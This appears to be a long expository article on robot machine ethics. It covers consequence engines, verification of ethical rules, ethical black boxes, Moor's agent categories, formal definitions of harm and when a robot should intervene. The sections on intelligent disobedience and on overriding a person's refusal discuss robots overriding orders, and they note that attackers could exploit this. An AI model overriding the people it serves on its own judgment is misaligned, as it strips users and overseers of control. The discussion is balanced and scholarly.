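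The software had applied the doctrine correctly, and each line of the description looked sensible. Dennis and Fisher conclude that having the people affected read and approve a system's rules is not enough. Even the developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a consequence of the lights being on, so that the lights themselves no longer count as bad.

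Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that engineers should check. The first is whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly. The 2019 proofs are of this kind, and they say those proofs did not establish whether the preferences matched anyone's values. The second is whether the rules are the right ones, which engineers can check through scenarios with an agreed answer. For example, they could check that the smart home always evacuates people in a fire, by day or by night.

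A minimally ethical robot could face a comparable scenario if a person knows about the hazard and wants to be left alone. The NAO robot would fail in this case because its simulation assumes that the human never knows which objects are dangerous. None of the 2019 proofs could reveal this failure, since the assumption is part of the predictions.

The property being checked can also contain mistakes. In the manuscript of the 2019 paper, the formula for the Third Law does not match the explanation next to it. According to the explanation, the robot accepts more danger to itself only to carry out an order or to protect the human. In the formula, the terms for human danger and robot danger are swapped. Read literally, the formula covers only cases in which the robot chose a task although another was safer for the human. The module never does that, so the formula is true however the module treats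 the robot's own safety. This is probably a typing error, but a model checker would have accepted the faulty formula without warning.

Another way to check the rules is to compare the robot's choices with those of experts. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposal for an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. This test would probably have revealed the fault in the smart home's rules if the dilemmas had included a fire at night.

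### Rules with exceptions

More recent work has focused on the rules, especially their sensitivity to context, which the 2015 language lacked. Several groups now write the rules in restricted English, in the form "when X happens, the robot does Y, unless Z is true". They call these SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that a user tells to open the curtains. The robot does so unless the user is undressed, in which case it explains why it will not. Under a further exception, it opens them anyway if the user is highly distressed. Under the convention in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the last exception that applies takes priority, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

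Exceptions make rules more likely to conflict. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe an assistive robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time.

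Each rule is reasonable, but model checking showed that the robot cannot always obey both. Suppose the person has fallen and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot must call by the third minute, but may not call before the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot always has time to call after the ban ends. But this weakens the person's refusal even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would leave the refusal intact, so people still have to decide how to resolve the conflicts that model checking finds.

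Checking rules in pairs can miss problems that arise only from the whole set. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that lets lawyers, ethicists and other non-programmers write such rules and check them for faults. According to Calinescu and colleagues, it can also detect when a set of rules fails to prevent something harmful or forbids something the robot needs to do. The tool's components had been used in nine case studies.

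Other researchers have kept the consequence engine but changed how it predicts harm. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a controller for a robot arm in which a deep learning model estimates the ethical risk, explicit rules determine the robot's obligations, and an override can intervene. The paper notes that learned methods often lack formal guarantees. A proof like the one by Dennis and colleagues could cover the explicit rules in such a system, but the learned risk estimate would remain an unproved input, as the simulator was in 2015.

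Researchers have also applied formal methods in more complicated settings. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Ghosh and Smith used model checking on an uncrewed aircraft whose possible actions were obligatory, permissible or forbidden. It adds that their method allows for changing circumstances and several agents at once.

### Recording why the robot acted

A proof completed before a robot is used does not help an investigator find out why it knocked somebody over. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed equipping every robot with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store its sensor readings and relevant internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the internal states of the ethical reasoning are crucial because they let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

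The 2019 NAO robot had such a recorder. At each update it stored the time, the robots' positions, the tasks under consideration and their scores, the module's beliefs, and the rule it applied. Bremner and colleagues used these records to reconstruct each decision. In the rescue experiment, the robot had five options. Three would have let the H-robot come too close to the danger, and the robot chose the one of the other two that kept itself further from the danger. A person can follow and dispute that explanation much more easily than a statement that one option scored 0.92 and another 0.08.

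The Bristol group built trial recorders for the e-puck and MIRO robots, then drafted a common standard (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022). In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) specify that data may flow only from robot to recorder, so that the recorder cannot influence what the robot does. They would also like users to be able to ask a robot, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that these two aims conflict, because a robot that answers from its own records has to read them. A separate program with no access to the motors could give the answers instead.

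The draft requires each record of the robot's operation to include the robot's clock time and a code for detecting corrupted data. Surprisingly, the most important fields, which cover sensors, motors, and the robot's decision and the reason for it, are all optional. A manufacturer could therefore meet the standard with a recorder that contained nothing about the robot's ethical reasoning.

Even a complete record cannot show whether a rescue was necessary. If the robot blocks a woman near a hole, the record will contain a forecast that she was about to fall, but nobody can observe what she would have done if the robot had stayed away. Investigators could count how many people fell when the robot made a similar forecast but could not reach them in time. They would need records from weeks or months of use, but under the draft standard the recorder overwrites its oldest records once its memory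 is full.

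## How far is this from full machine ethics?

The Bristol robots apply one fixed set of priorities to the harms they predict. This puts them well below humans on both scales researchers commonly use to classify moral machines. Winfield calls them explicit ethical agents, which he defines as machines that can reason about ethics. They fit this short definition but not the fuller one that James Moor, the philosopher who introduced the term, gave in 2007.

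### Moor's four kinds of agent

Moor, who taught at Dartmouth College, sorted machines into four kinds in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, described them as follows:

| Kind of agent | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them | A watch that helps its owner arrive on time |
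| Implicit ethical agent | Behaves well in fixed situations because its designers built in ethical considerations, usually safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | Has general principles of conduct, or acts as if it had, and interprets them to fit various kinds of situation | The robots in Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | Judges a wide variety of situations, can often justify its judgments, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human |

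Moor says that an implicit agent acts according to ethics, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right amount without storing anything about honesty. An explicit agent acts from ethics, as Asimov's robots do when they consult their laws before acting. Moor adds that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

Most robots are ethical impact agents. A robot that stops when someone walks in front of it is an implicit ethical agent. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, a 2018 paper that Winfield co-wrote, recommends that designers make every robot and AI system an implicit ethical agent.

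### Wallach and Allen's scale

*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) explains that Wallach and Allen avoided the question of what counts as an agent by looking at a machine's autonomy and its "sensitivity to values". As both increase, the machine moves through three stages.

In operational morality, designers and users have made all the moral decisions in advance. Wallach and Allen's example is a gun with a childproof safety catch. In functional morality, the machine can assess and respond to some moral features of a situation. An autopilot that avoids sharp turns for the passengers' comfort has plenty of autonomy but little moral sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical problems is more sensitive, though it has hardly any autonomy. Full moral agency means the machine is responsible for what it does, as an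 adult is.

The Bristol robots belong at the low end of functional morality. They choose actions without a human operator, and they respond to the morally important fact that somebody is about to be hurt. But physical harm is almost the only such fact they can represent; the NAO robots could also represent an order.

### An ethics of consequences

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield writes that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the 2014 paper and concluded that the robot is a consequentialist. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its results.

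Most philosophers do not hold that view, but Reilly-Cooper thinks the robot can count as ethical in a limited sense even if they are right. Any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so a robot that responds to consequences responds to one kind of moral consideration. She does not claim that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield adds that a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that has duties or a virtuous character.

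The consequence engine scores only outcomes, so pushing someone into a hole scores the same as letting her fall in. Suppose two people are about to fall, and the robot can stop them only by knocking a bystander into the hole, which would startle them into halting. In the version of the engine that adds up harm to humans, doing nothing scores 20 and pushing the bystander scores 10, so the robot pushes the bystander.

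Many people would call that murder, and it would break the part of Asimov's First Law that bans injuring people. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of the field, treats Asimov's laws as a consequentialist framework. That description fits the Bristol engine better than it fits the laws, because the laws begin by prohibiting a type of action.

### Is the robot an explicit ethical agent?

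In 2014, Winfield and colleagues denied that their robot was ethical in any formal sense. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said of the e-puck's rescues of a single proxy human that, to the best of his knowledge, "this was the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot". The two statements are compatible, because the denial was about what an ethicist would accept and the later claim was about Moor's third category. Winfield had already argued for that claim in the 2015 Robohub article. Step by step, and with Reilly-Cooper's point as the second premise, the argument is:

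1. An explicit ethical agent is a machine that can reason about ethics.
2. Whether somebody comes to harm is an ethical matter.
3. The robot predicts the harm that each of its possible actions would lead to, and uses a rule about harm to choose between them.
4. Choosing in this way is reasoning about ethics.
5. The robot is therefore an explicit ethical agent.

The second and third premises are hard to deny, so the dispute is about the fourth and the first.

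A critic of the fourth premise can point to machines that deal with harm but plainly do not reason about ethics. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* gives the example of a heart monitor in an intensive care ward. Lives depend on it, but it does not need to reflect on what it ought to do. Moor's example is closer to the Bristol robot. He counts the device that warns pilots of an approaching plane as an implicit agent, although, like the robot, it has to anticipate a collision with somebody else.

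Unlike this warning device, the Bristol robot simulates its own possible actions and accepts damage to itself to protect someone else. Accepting damage is the better reason to call its behaviour ethical, because it settles a conflict between two parties' interests, although the engineers chose how to settle it when they wrote the rule.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues press this objection by imagining a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and calculates which action gives the best result. They say that such a machine is only an implicit agent, just as maximising correct arithmetic does not make a calculator a moral agent. They say the same of a machine that works out the numbers itself, if it has no autonomy in doing so. The Bristol robot comes close to fitting this description. Its simulator works out that a person will fall, but the engineers decided how bad a fall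 is compared with a bump.

They also suggest telling implicit and explicit agents apart by asking what we would say if the machine did something wrong. We would say that a toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. An explicit agent decides for itself how to apply its rules, so it could do wrong without being defective. If the Bristol robot had a clear path to one person and let her fall, its makers would look for a bug, so on this test it is an implicit agent.

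Their claim that a machine cannot be an explicit agent if anyone can guarantee its good behaviour is less convincing. It implies that a robot would stop being an explicit agent once somebody proved that it always chose correctly. We don't think this way about people. A woman may return a lost wallet for a moral reason even if her friends are certain that she will return it.

In the same year, Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* listed the consequence engine and a "governor" for military robots as explicit in Moor's sense. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give that governor as an example of an implicit agent, so researchers evidently do not agree on what "explicit" means.

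Objecting that the robot merely runs a program is not enough. Moor replies that a chess computer has neither consciousness nor free will but can still play chess, because it takes in the relevant information and processes it well. This comparison helps the Bristol robot less than it first appears to, because a chess program can handle any legal position, including ones nobody has seen before, while the e-puck can handle only one kind of danger, with one kind of response.

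Winfield summarises Moor's explicit ethical agent as "a machine that can reason about ethics", which omits two of Moor's requirements. An explicit agent deals with "a variety of situations", and when its principles conflict it can work out a resolution that fits the facts. The e-puck had a single principle and dithered when that principle favoured neither proxy human. The NAO robots had three principles, but their designers had already ranked them, so the robots had no conflict to resolve.

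The 2018 paper *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* defines explicit agents more loosely, as those that "directly encode or learn ethics" and act accordingly. The Bristol robots easily meet this definition, but so would a car with one line of code that puts protecting pedestrians above avoiding damage to itself. A category that broad is not very informative. By Moor's fuller definition, the Bristol robots are implicit agents with an unusually flexible safety system, close to the border of the explicit category. Moor wrote in 2007 that an explicit ethical robot was still "futuristic".

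A few philosophers would reject the question. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that anything less than a full ethical agent is not an agent at all. *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?* describes the usual reason for this view, which is that agency requires intention and choice, and a robot that merely executes an algorithm has neither. If that is right, no existing robot should be called an "explicit ethical agent". It would still be worth asking which robots can handle more than one moral consideration, and some earlier designs could.

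### Principles learned from ethicists

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a NAO robot to remind patients to take their medicine. In their 2010 *Scientific American* article, *Robot Be Good*, they wrote that it was, to their knowledge, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle. Vanderelst and Winfield knew of this work. Even if the e-puck is an explicit ethical agent, it does not seem to be the first.

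The Andersons started from prima facie duties, which are obligations that people should normally meet but that a stronger obligation can override. Their robot has three: to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's right to refuse it. The Andersons gave a learning program a set of cases in which people had judged a decision to be ethically correct. The program looked for a general rule that fitted them all, so the Andersons did not rank the duties themselves.

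The rule it found was that a robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. To apply the rule, the robot needs a doctor's figures for how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine should do, and how quickly each would take effect. As time passes, the robot recalculates how well it is meeting each duty. It might remind a patient to take a mild painkiller and then accept a refusal. If the patient refuses a heart drug, the predicted harm grows until the robot emails the doctor.

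Unlike the Bristol design, this one includes a value that can count against a rescue. The robot has a reason to leave the patient alone, and it needs a stronger reason to interfere. It can also cite its principle when someone asks why it acted. But it relies on the doctor for the forecast that the Bristol robot would get from its simulator.

A later system, GenEth, compares two actions on several ethical features. It might learn, for example, that a small loss of patient safety is worse than a large loss of privacy. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that one version for a simulated NAO robot chose among six actions, and that its principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own preferred action.

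The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on their own where ethicists disagree. That is sensible for medicine reminders, because a robot can refer a hard case to a nurse. It is less helpful when two people are walking towards a hole, since there is no time to ask anyone and both would fall if the robot waited.

### Rules that forbid an action

The roboticist Ron Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* says that researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor is a separate module that intercepts any proposed action involving lethal force, and it works in two stages:

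1. It collects evidence about the situation, expresses it in logical form and compares it with a list of prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it.
2. If the action passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to destroy the target with the least damage to anything else.

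The Bristol robot has no equivalent of the first stage, where a prohibition can rule out an attack however good its predicted results are. A ban on pushing people would have protected the bystander at the hole in the same way. The second stage does resemble the consequence engine, because both compare outcomes. The original governor was purely reactive, so it could stop a weapon from firing but could not send a robot to help anyone.

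Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation and assumed that the system could identify targets accurately, which is a large assumption on a battlefield. The laws of war also require an attack's harm to be proportionate to its military aim, and Nallur says that no known governor could make that judgment. Rules in general pose this difficulty, because many important ones contain words such as "proportionate" or "reasonable" that somebody has to interpret.

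### Several theories in one machine

Another project, HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), can use more than one moral theory. Its developers write each theory as a set of logical formulas and give the program a diagram of which actions cause which results. The program then checks whether each theory permits a given action. In the bystander example, a consequentialist formula would permit the push, and a formula that bans using one person's injury to save others would forbid it.

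Such a system can reveal that an action is controversial, which a single score hides, but someone still has to decide which theory the robot should follow when the theories disagree. Nallur also points out that a person has to draw up the causal diagram in advance and the program cannot revise it when circumstances change. The Bristol simulator, by contrast, works out what would cause what again every half second. It could therefore supply predictions for the formulas to evaluate.

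### Top-down and bottom-up

Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach sorted designs of this kind into three approaches in 2005. In a top-down approach, engineers turn an ethical theory or a set of rules into a program. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, feedback or simulated evolution rather than from principles given in advance. A hybrid approach combines the two.

Winfield swapped the first two labels in his 2025 talk, using "top down" for training and "bottom up" for rules. He described all of his own work as bottom-up and the Andersons' as the only top-down example he knew of. In the original terms, the Bristol robots are top-down, because their designers wrote the rule by hand, and so is Arkin's governor. The Andersons' robot is best described as a hybrid, because its list of duties came from moral theory and it learned from cases how to balance them.

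People can read a top-down rule and prove things about it, but somebody has to think of the rule first. A bottom-up system may learn distinctions that nobody thought to write down, but it also learns the mistakes in its examples and is often hard to inspect. The Andersons avoided the inspection problem because their program learned a rule that can be stated in one sentence. They also ended the learning before the robot was used, so the robot applies a fixed rule, much as the e-puck does.

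### Whose dilemma is it?

The e-puck's failure to choose between two proxy humans attracted publicity as an example of a robot in an "ethical trap". Some computer ethicists replied that the trap is for roboticists, not robots. They accept that computers make decisions, in the sense of selecting among options, but argue that a decision is an ethical one only if it is part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise. The robot develops none, so they think it is misleading to say it made ethical decisions.

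The experiment supports their description of the robot. The robot had no lasting memory, as Winfield and colleagues note in their 2015 slides, so it learned nothing from one run to the next. It also had no representation of a dilemma, only two sets of nearly equal scores. Only the researchers faced a moral choice, when they decided not to give the robot a tie-breaking rule.

Winfield can accept much of this criticism without giving up his claim. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he writes that responsibility for robots' good behaviour "must always lie with human beings", whether or not the robots have explicit ethical rules. He also calls his robot an ethical zombie, so he never claimed that it felt torn. He can reply that Moor's third category requires neither responsibility nor learning, and that his critics are applying a standard closer to that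 for a full ethical agent.

He could add that the standard is questionable even for people. An experienced nurse who respects a patient's refusal may learn nothing from it, yet she has made an ethical decision. The critics might answer that she is using expertise she developed earlier, and the robot never had any. That seems right, but it changes the argument from one about learning to one about understanding. A robot could in principle learn from every run and still not understand why falling into a hole is bad.

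The reply therefore works for the rescues of a single proxy human, where the robot applied a rule about harm, but not for the dilemma, which that rule could not settle.

### What a perfect simulator would still leave out

In 2015, Winfield wrote that there was a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents, and that crossing it would almost certainly take something close to human intelligence. Better prediction alone would not be enough. Suppose the Bristol robot had a perfect simulator that predicted every consequence of blocking a woman's path to the hole, including that she would miss her bus and feel humiliated in front of her colleagues. A person would still have to supply scores for how bad those consequences are compared with a bruise or a small risk of a fall.

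Dennis and Fisher point out that some moral considerations are not physical events. Simulating movement cannot establish whether an action threatens somebody's free will, and is unlikely to settle what information may pass between family members. They propose giving a robot a specialised reasoner for each ethical feature, all reporting to a central "arbiter". This would let the robot take more into account, but people would still have to choose the features and decide how the arbiter should weigh them.

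Moor thinks the most serious obstacle even to explicit ethical robots is that computers lack common sense. A robot can protect people only from things it can recognise as harmful, and in ordinary life there is no complete list of those. He is less worried about robots' lack of empathy, because a robot might infer people's needs from their behaviour without sharing their feelings.

A full ethical agent would also need to be able to question its own rule. Nallur observes that a small slip in the NAO robot's code could reverse its priorities. The robot would then steer people towards danger instead of away from it, and nothing in its software would detect the error, whereas a person who found herself doing this would be horrified.

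Finally, a full ethical agent can often justify what it did. Current language models can write a fluent moral justification for almost any choice, so fluency is weak evidence of this ability. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warn that a machine might offer good reasons unrelated to what caused its behaviour. A real justification states the reason the agent acted on, and the agent drops that reason if it turns out to be bad. If the woman said she had seen the hole and was about to step around it, a full ethical agent would understand that it should have left her alone. The Bristol robots could respond only to a scripted reply.

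## When should a robot step in, and when should it leave a person alone?

A robot should step in when it expects to prevent more harm than it causes. On the Bristol scale, where a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, that means blocking someone only if the chance of a fall is above 40%. But this calculation leaves out whether the person wants help, and it depends on what counts as harm.

### Worse off than otherwise

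The most widely accepted definition of harm is a comparison. An action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into something a program can calculate. They pick a default action for comparison and ask how the person would have fared if the agent had taken it:

harm = max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

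Here U measures how good an outcome is by the person's own preferences. If she would have been worse off under the default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. When it is uncertain what would have happened, the formula averages over the possibilities.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for treatment 1.

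The consequence engine scores only outcomes, so it would rate the two treatments as equally good. But it already has the numbers to compare each action with standing still, because it simulates both from the same starting state in every cycle. For example, when the robot knocks a bystander into the hole to save two other people, this comparison shows that the push harms the bystander by 10.

Richens and colleagues let the designer subtract an extra penalty from an action's value, equal to the harm multiplied by a number λ. The push leads to one fall and is worth −10 − 10λ. Doing nothing leads to two falls and is worth −20, so any λ above 1 protects the bystander. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, no score based only on actions and outcomes can replace this comparison, because for every such score the environment could change in a way that makes the best-scoring action needlessly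 harmful.

The difficulty is choosing the default. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but hardly anyone would say she harmed him. If she is a shop assistant withholding clubs he has already paid for, she does harm him. The choice of default also determines whether a robot can do harm by standing still. If standing still is the default, a robot that lets someone fall has done no harm by definition. If the default is a rescue that involves a bump, standing still harms that person by 10 − 4 = 6.

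Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking the question choose the default, but their examples suggest that it depends on duty. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient, while a passer-by with no duty of care only fails to help. By that reasoning, a robot bought to watch over someone harms her if it lets her fall. A passing delivery robot that does nothing does not harm her, though we might still condemn it.

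### Does a bump that prevents a fall count as harm?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Their main example closely resembles the Bristol robot's bump. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence. Bob is hurt, but less badly than if the cars had collided.

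Beckers and colleagues score hitting the stationary car 0, hitting the fence 0.5 and no injury 1, with no injury as the default. To find out what caused Bob's injury, they hold fixed the fact that he never hit the stationary car. If the car had not hit the fence either, he would have been unhurt, so by their definition the car harmed him. But he would have been hurt more if the car had done nothing. They therefore deny that this was "strict" harm, and the manufacturer can argue that hitting the fence was justified.

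If the robot bumps a woman away from the hole, she is in Bob's position. The robot harms her, but not strictly, because she would otherwise have fallen. Richens and colleagues would put the direct harm of the bump at 4 and the total harm, which takes the fall into account, at zero. They use total harm when the agent acted to prevent the worse outcome, as the robot did. If she was never going to fall, both figures are 4.

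Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If alerting Bob counts as an option, the car did strictly harm him. Likewise, if a shout would have stopped the woman, the robot strictly harmed her by bumping into her. The e-puck could only choose between moves, so its engine could identify the least harmful move but not that a shout would have been better.

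Each group has a good objection to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here should be no treatment. The choice of default matters for robots too, because a manufacturer could make its own rescue procedure the default and then claim that no robot following it ever harmed anyone.

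Richens and colleagues respond with the example of a drowning soldier whose officer does not swim out to save him. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier because no rescue is under way, but a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The soldier would have died either way, yet under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him. An accident investigator who used that definition could blame a robot for failing to act even when nothing it could have done would have helped.

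### How likely must a fall be?

Let p be the probability that the woman will fall if the robot leaves her alone. The expected harm of leaving her is then 10p. If blocking her always works and always costs 4, the robot should block her when

10p > 4, or p > 0.4.

Like the scores behind it, this threshold is only an illustration.

Even a robot that applies the rule perfectly will block many people who would not have fallen. Of every ten people it blocks at p = 0.4, six are in this group, and bumping them does 6 × 4 = 24 points of harm. The other four are each better off by 10 − 4 = 6 points, which also adds up to 24, so at the threshold the robot does as much good as harm.

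An interception can also fail. Suppose it prevents the fall with probability s, and the robot bumps into the woman whether or not it succeeds. Suppose too that she has told the robot to keep away, and that overriding her costs another k points. Blocking her then costs 4 + k + 10p(1 − s), so the robot should do it only if

p > (4 + k) / (10s).

| Cost of overriding an objection (k) | Blocking always works | Blocking works 80% of the time | Blocking works half the time |
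|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Never block |
| 4 | 0.80 | Never block | Never block |

If the robot fails only by arriving too late to touch her, a failed attempt does her no additional harm, and the threshold stays at 0.4 when she has not objected. An objection can also lower p, because someone who says "I've seen it" is less likely to fall. If her answer lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1, the robot should leave her alone even if k is zero.

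A designer who thinks it worse to injure a safe person than to miss a rescue can use the penalty λ. Blocking has a benefit of 6 if the person would have fallen and a harm of 4 if not, so the robot should block when 6p > 4(1 + λ)(1 − p). The threshold for p is again 0.4 with λ = 0, and it rises to 0.57 with λ = 1 and 0.67 with λ = 2.

The threshold is lower if the robot intervenes gently. If it only makes the woman walk around it, a loss of 1 point, it should block her whenever p is above 0.1, and up to nine in ten of its interventions could be needless. Each needless intervention would be trivial, but people who used that pavement every day would soon want the robot removed.

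Asimov's First Law allows no threshold of risk below which a robot may leave a person alone. After their simulated robot's false alarm, Alvarez and colleagues point out that a plan that will probably succeed may satisfy a utilitarian, but not a law that forbids allowing any harm. Taken literally, the law would require the robot to block anyone with the slightest chance of falling.

### A competent adult who accepts the risk

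Suppose a woman drops her phone into the hole and climbs down to get it. The consequence engine correctly predicts that she will end up in the hole, and it gives that outcome a score of 10. That score is wrong, because she would rather be in the hole with her phone than be kept on the pavement by a robot. Raising the threshold would not help, because the error is in the score rather than the prediction.

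The robot still has some reason to stop her. People misjudge risks, and the robot may have detected a live cable that she has not noticed. A delay is also much easier to make up for than a broken neck.

A robot that always put safety first would be intolerable to live with. Alvarez and colleagues note that it could protect its owners by never letting them leave the house, or by frightening them into staying in, without breaking any of Asimov's laws. They consider widening "harm" to include the loss of autonomy. But people disagree about what violates their autonomy, so each user would have to set part of the rule, which would then no longer be simple or universal.

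John Stuart Mill discussed almost the same case in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto a bridge that others know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, they may pull him back. This does not really infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, they should warn him and let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

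Mill's rule suits the robot well. It should warn the woman climbing down about the cable, then leave her alone. It may block the woman staring at her phone if there is no time to warn her. But the robot would have difficulty recognising Mill's exceptions, because they depend on a person's state of mind. Children are the easiest exception to identify, and for them the designer could take the scores from somebody else. Beckers and colleagues mention that a parent's view of what is good for a child may be the right one to use.

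### An order that conflicts with safety

A guide dog learns to disobey. If its handler tells it to go forward and a car is coming, it stays where it is. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems that work with people should be capable of it too. She uses a model that she developed with Peter Stone, in which the robot goes through five steps:

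1. It keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety.
2. It works out what the handler wants right now.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get it.
4. It checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If there is a conflict, it proposes another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the order.

A robot that follows these steps can object early. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but the route leads to a crossing she cannot manage. The robot suggests a different route straight away, and the handler still gets to her destination. The consequence engine could not do this because it looks only ten seconds ahead.

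The best argument for a guide dog's disobedience is that its handler would want it. She cannot see the car, and she chose a dog that she knew would sometimes refuse. A stranger on the pavement has not agreed to let a robot overrule them. The dog also refuses only to move its own body, whereas a robot that ignores "get out of my way" controls another person's movement. The NAO experiment that set an order against safety did not test this harder case, because the order concerned only where the robot should go.

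There are also practical reasons to obey. The person may know something that the robot doesn't. Mirsky warns that counterintuitive disobedience can erode people's trust even when it turns out well, and that disobedience makes it harder to decide who is responsible for an accident. An attacker might also exploit a robot's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards.

She therefore proposes limits for early research. The robot and the person should share the same goals, designers should keep ultimate control, and the robot should have clear boundaries on what it may do by itself. Her example is that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions. That would rule out the bump in the original pavement example, although she argues elsewhere in the paper that some contact between robots and people is acceptable.

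Mirsky finds that robots that take control from a person are most common in navigation, where the goal is clear, the rules are well defined and the sensor data are immediate. She thinks taking control is riskier when the robot has to model what people intend. Rescuing a pedestrian is harder than it looks because it is a navigation task that also depends on the pedestrian's intentions. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) formulates disobedience mathematically. It uses Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices with uncertain results.

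### Two people and time to save only one

The dithering e-puck showed that a robot needs some way to choose between two people, even if the choice is arbitrary. Suppose it could save Ann with a probability of 0.9 and Ben, who is further away, with a probability of 0.6. There are at least three defensible rules:

| Rule | Ann's chance of rescue | Ben's chance of rescue | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
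| Go to the person it is more likely to save | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Toss a coin | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Draw lots, weighted 60:40 towards Ann | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.78 |

The argument for always going to Ann is that more people survive. If Ann and Ben didn't know in advance who would be nearer, both would want the robot to go to the nearer person, because that rule gives each the best overall chance of surviving. The argument for a lottery is that Ben's life matters as much as Ann's, and being further from a robot is a poor reason to have no chance of rescue. This argument is more persuasive when the same people are always further away, for example because the robot is kept in one wing of a building.

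The Bergen robot went to whoever was in greater danger. But the person closest to the hole is often the one the robot is least likely to reach in time, so danger should count only if the robot can do something about it.

A designer might also want the robot to help a child before an adult, since a child has more life to lose and is less able to save herself. But the robot would have to judge ages at a glance, and once it could rank people by age, its owner could ask it to rank them by something worse. A prior duty is a better reason to favor someone. If Ben had bought the robot to look after him, he could reasonably expect it to come to him first.

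When a robot can save only one of two people, the definitions of harm do not determine which one it should save. If standing still is the default action, the robot harms neither person, whichever it saves. If being unhurt is the default level of well-being, it strictly harms the person it does not save.

### Protecting people's options instead

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose a rule that needs no list of harms. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later perceive. Formally, it is the channel capacity between the two, a quantity from information theory:

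E = max I(A; S′)

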